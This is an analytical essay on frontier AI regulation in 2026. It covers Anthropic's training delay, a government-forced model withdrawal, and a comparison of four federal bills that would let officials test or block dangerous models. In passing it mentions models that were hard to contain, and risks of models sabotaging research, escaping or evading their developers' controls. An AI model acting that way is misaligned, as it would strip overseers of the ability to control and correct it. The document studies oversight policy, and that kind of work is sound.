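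Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

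OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic conceded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. A pause on releases protects against customers who would misuse a model, but does not stop the model from sabotaging research, escaping or being stolen. It may increase some of these risks if the company does more internal research with the computing power that would have served customers. Anthropic's better security, the 14-day wait and outside evaluators working inside the company are more relevant to these risks.

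The Future of Life Institute had raised a related problem in its 2026 index, reporting that outside testers of an OpenAI model finished only after the model had been used widely inside the company. In a 2023 open letter, the institute had asked every laboratory to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, about four times as long as Anthropic's delay.

Other critics object to Anthropic's part in the race itself. Nolan reports that shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. After the delay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still called the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argued that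 by racing to build more powerful AI, it encourages others to do the same. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also pull its rivals toward better practices, partly because job candidates tell other employers why they chose Anthropic. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

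The argument about job candidates is more convincing for practices that rivals can copy with little effort, such as publishing a Risk Report, than for giving up months of progress. OpenAI shelved its model before Anthropic's delay, so that decision is not evidence that the delay persuaded anyone. A better test will be whether any competitor delays training or adopts a waiting period without an incident or a law forcing it to.

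## Laws that tighten as AI advances, and powers to block a model

Anthropic itself chose the length of its training delay and will decide when to end it. Bengio and colleagues had wanted the law to govern such decisions, through strict requirements that take effect when AI reaches set milestones. The United States still has no such law. In June 2026 its government instead used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and members of Congress have since proposed several ways to give officials clearer power to block a model.

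### Automatic triggers and discretionary powers

A legislature can write an automatic trigger into law, so that every covered developer takes on certain duties once AI can do a specified thing. It can also give an official discretionary power to act against a model. Developers can plan for an automatic trigger and cannot persuade an official to overlook it, but legislators have to guess years ahead which abilities will matter. An official with discretion can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, but may also hesitate, or act for reasons that have little to do with safety.

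An automatic trigger needs a measurable milestone, a body that certifies when AI has reached it, a rule for who bears the burden of proof, and a way to relax the requirements later. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to measure a milestone. Suppose Congress had imposed strict duties once AI doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's November estimate for Anthropic had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the pace might or might not have doubled. The duties would apply if the company had to show that the pace had not doubled, but not if a regulator had to show that it had.

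When a threshold counts as met also depends on who certifies it. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the company declared that it had.

Congress could use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, as a certifier. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill announced by Rep. Whitesides's office, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The bill responds to a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tracking would not restrict anyone, but a law that tightens when AI reaches a milestone would need this kind of measurement.

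Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements to ease if progress slowed. But AI developers rarely lose an ability once they have it, so a law would need some other trigger for easing them, such as better safeguards, evidence that the ability is less dangerous than people feared, or an expiry date that forces Congress to vote again.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the main federal bills, would be easier to relax than to tighten. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a new under secretary of commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Raising it would spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models are already below the current threshold, so the bill's emergency orders could not have stopped them. The under secretary would also review the minimum requirements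 for company safety frameworks every year and could tighten them.

### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and its main interest in the subject was overriding state AI safety laws. That changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations.

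In early June an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

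Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. No statute here requires companies to get permission before they act, but a company that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to seek it, even if the review is officially voluntary.

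One forced withdrawal and one limited release are weak evidence that every developer now needs permission. The current arrangement may even be worse than licensing, because a licensing law would normally specify what companies have to show, how long officials may take and where to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials hold different companies to the same standard.

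On 29 September President Trump and AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

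Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. That may be acceptable for a first round, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious problem cannot make the company or the government act on it.

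### Four federal proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico published in October, and none of the four is law.

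The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

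Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
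| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| What triggers action | An imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Any planned release | A model that misses government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
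| Who has to prove what | The commerce secretary has to justify an order at a hearing (July text) | The developer has to win approval | The developer has to meet the standards | The government has to convince a judge of the imminent risk |
| How a model is stopped | An order lasting 45 or 90 days (July text) | The regulator withholds approval | The commerce secretary blocks the release | A court blocks the model |
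| Stronger state laws | Stay in force (revised text) | Stay in force | Stay in force | Some would lose force |

The July FRONTIER text divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. All developers of covered models would have to publish a transparency report on each new model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed verifier.

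A company has to meet both tests, so one that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need a verifier. A company that had sold almost nothing would not even need a safety framework, however capable its models were.

The bills also differ on models that a company uses only internally, which have become a large part of the risk. The SAFE draft calls for government tests before internal use as well as release. The July FRONTIER text lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use in an emergency. A release license like the MONITOR Act's is less useful here because the most dangerous model may be one its developer never tries to release.

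### Approval before release, or proof in court

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues proposed, because the developer may not release a model without approval. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government, since the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). Officials could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

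In the invented example of 1,000 new models, each of the 875 that passed the test still had a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, so a regulator with a 1% limit would hold them all back until it had more evidence. A government that had to convince a judge could stop none of them, because its only evidence would be a test they had passed. It would have a better case against the 125 flagged models, but would still have to show that the danger was imminent.

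Imminence may be the harder part to prove. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people within the next two years (again, invented figures). That is 100,000 expected deaths, but the developer's lawyers would point out that no particular attack is on its way.

The July FRONTIER text also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today would qualify even if the harm might be years away. But a court could decide that Congress wrote "imminent" to reserve the power for emergencies. If the sponsors meant the literal reading, they could make this clear by dropping "imminent".

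A dispute may take weeks, so it also matters whether the model stays available in the meantime. Under the July text, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer can then ask for a hearing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a similar arrangement, in which the government could block an unsafe model and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. If the government has to go to court first, people can keep using the model until a judge acts. An order that arrives after a week may be useless if anyone can download the model.

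Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June withdrawal supports the second point, since the Commerce Department relied on export rules to act. The July FRONTIER text would have a similar effect, because its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would replace the improvised use of export rules with a power the secretary can use immediately.

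Anthropic replied that the draft contains sensible policies it has promoted since June. The company has reason to want a judge involved, because the government forced its models off the market. In 2024 it also warned California that inexperienced officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. After safety advocates objected to the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

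Neely gives Anthropic credit for proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that companies tend to propose tests they can pass. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own safety policy, which recommends that every developer at the research threshold make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Under the draft, a developer with no such argument could still release its model unless the government proved an imminent danger.

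### Who does the testing

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts and Anthropic's draft all depend on private evaluators. In the July FRONTIER text, a verifier judges whether a very large developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The test sets no limit on that risk, so a model that added 8,000 expected deaths a year could pass if the verifier thought its medical uses would save 10,000 lives.

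If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends changes, and the developer must respond in writing within 14 days. The verifier then says whether it considers the response adequate, and the developer sends the main findings to the under secretary. If the model also poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A model that fails the assessment can therefore stay on the market as long as the danger is not imminent.

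Private evaluators have a conflict of interest if their income comes from the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators, provided that the payment does not depend on the results. But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again. The July FRONTIER text goes further by licensing verifiers. A verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and could lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing the license would be the main deterrent against poor verification, because the text protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct.

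Government testing, as in the SAFE draft, avoids this conflict but needs skilled staff. OpenAI has proposed a system of tests before release that would let a developer release its model if the test ran late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) concluded that such a requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. If CAISI could test 10 models a year and companies finished 20, 10 would be released untested under OpenAI's rule, while under a strict approval rule they would have to wait.

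The institute also noted that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for the next few years, because one well-funded team could know five companies closely, and so few companies couldn't support many competing verifiers. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions. His MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would provide outside scrutiny in different ways, and Congress could combine them by having government staff check a sample of the private assessments.

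### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Unlike the other proposals, the SAFE draft would let CAISI require developers to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to keep a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

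A limit on capabilities targets what regulators care about, but a developer may learn only after training that its model exceeds the limit. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored about seven points higher on the company's capability index than its best public model. If the limit had been five points above the public model, the company would have exceeded it by almost two points and would already have the model. CAISI would need another rule for such cases, such as requiring the developer to lock the model away until the limit rises to the model's level.

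A limit on inputs is easier to obey, because a developer can count its chips before it starts. But it would not restrict improvements in methods. In the example from Anthropic's policy, freezing computing power would cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold. If AI then sped up research and made methods 27 times as efficient in a year, the gain would be 27-fold, three times what it was before the freeze.

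This is why the power to require human oversight may matter most. A regulator worried about runaway progress could require people to approve each major research decision, or impose a waiting period before a new model works on its successor, like the 14-day period Anthropic has experimented with. Such rules would slow research at the point where AI speeds it up. They would also be hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company, because a hurried employee can approve hundreds of AI decisions without reading them.

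The draft permits CAISI to set these limits and does not tie them to a milestone. Its wording also has developers specify the bounds themselves. If CAISI could not reject a loose bound, the result might resemble the company safety frameworks, in which each developer chose its own thresholds.

### Objections and replies

Any power to block a model can be used for political purposes. A commerce secretary might threaten a company that had criticized the president, or spare one whose executives were generous donors. Under the July FRONTIER text, the secretary appoints the under secretary and must consult that official before issuing an order, but may ignore the advice. A forum post criticizes the bill under the title *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

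A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes some substantial protections in the same text. A final order needs a written finding, every order has to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary has to justify the order at an expedited hearing if the developer asks for one. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, though the secretary can renew a final order by making a new finding. Courts can review the orders, and Congress receives a copy of each. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so a provisional order could have covered it, but the secretary would have had to give a reason and say what Anthropic could do to have the order lifted.

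These protections work less well for licensing. An emergency order is rare and public, and the secretary has to defend it. Under a licensing system, every release needs approval, and an official who wants to punish a company can delay it. Published standards and a deadline for each decision would help, although a deadline is only safe if the agency has enough staff to meet it. An automatic trigger leaves the least room for favoritism, as long as the body that certifies it is independent of the White House.

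Licensing could also protect the leading companies, which can afford the evaluators and may help write the standards. The spending tiers in the July FRONTIER text address this fairly well for ordinary startups, since a verifier becomes compulsory only after $10 billion in AI spending. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill unusually promising. Under the exemption, though, a small company that distills a leading model could end up with some of the same dangerous abilities and few of the duties.

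The objection about foreign rivals is stronger. American law can stop a foreign company from selling in the United States but cannot make it slow down at home, and a long delay for American developers could erase their lead. A short emergency order would reduce that lead only slightly. Limits on capability growth could reduce it much more if they lasted for years, so they make most sense as part of an international agreement. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for joint work on tools, which could help countries check that others were keeping to such an agreement.

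Still, a national law would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, because the law would also bind its main competitors, which are American. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so each worries at least as much about the others as about foreign developers.

The biggest weakness of the SAFE draft is delay. Hashim and colleagues agree, although they consider the draft the strongest of the three bills. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent rate of progress in training methods, any compute threshold in the law would be badly out of date by then.

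Some of the wait is unavoidable because an agency has to hire people and write standards before it can apply them. The July FRONTIER text allows 180 days for its main regulations and a year for the first frameworks and audits, which is faster but still slow compared with AI development. Congress could shorten the gap by starting with duties that need no new standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. A law could require developers to submit their safety work from the first day, including unredacted risk assessments like the ones Anthropic already shows to METR, while the agency works out how to evaluate it.
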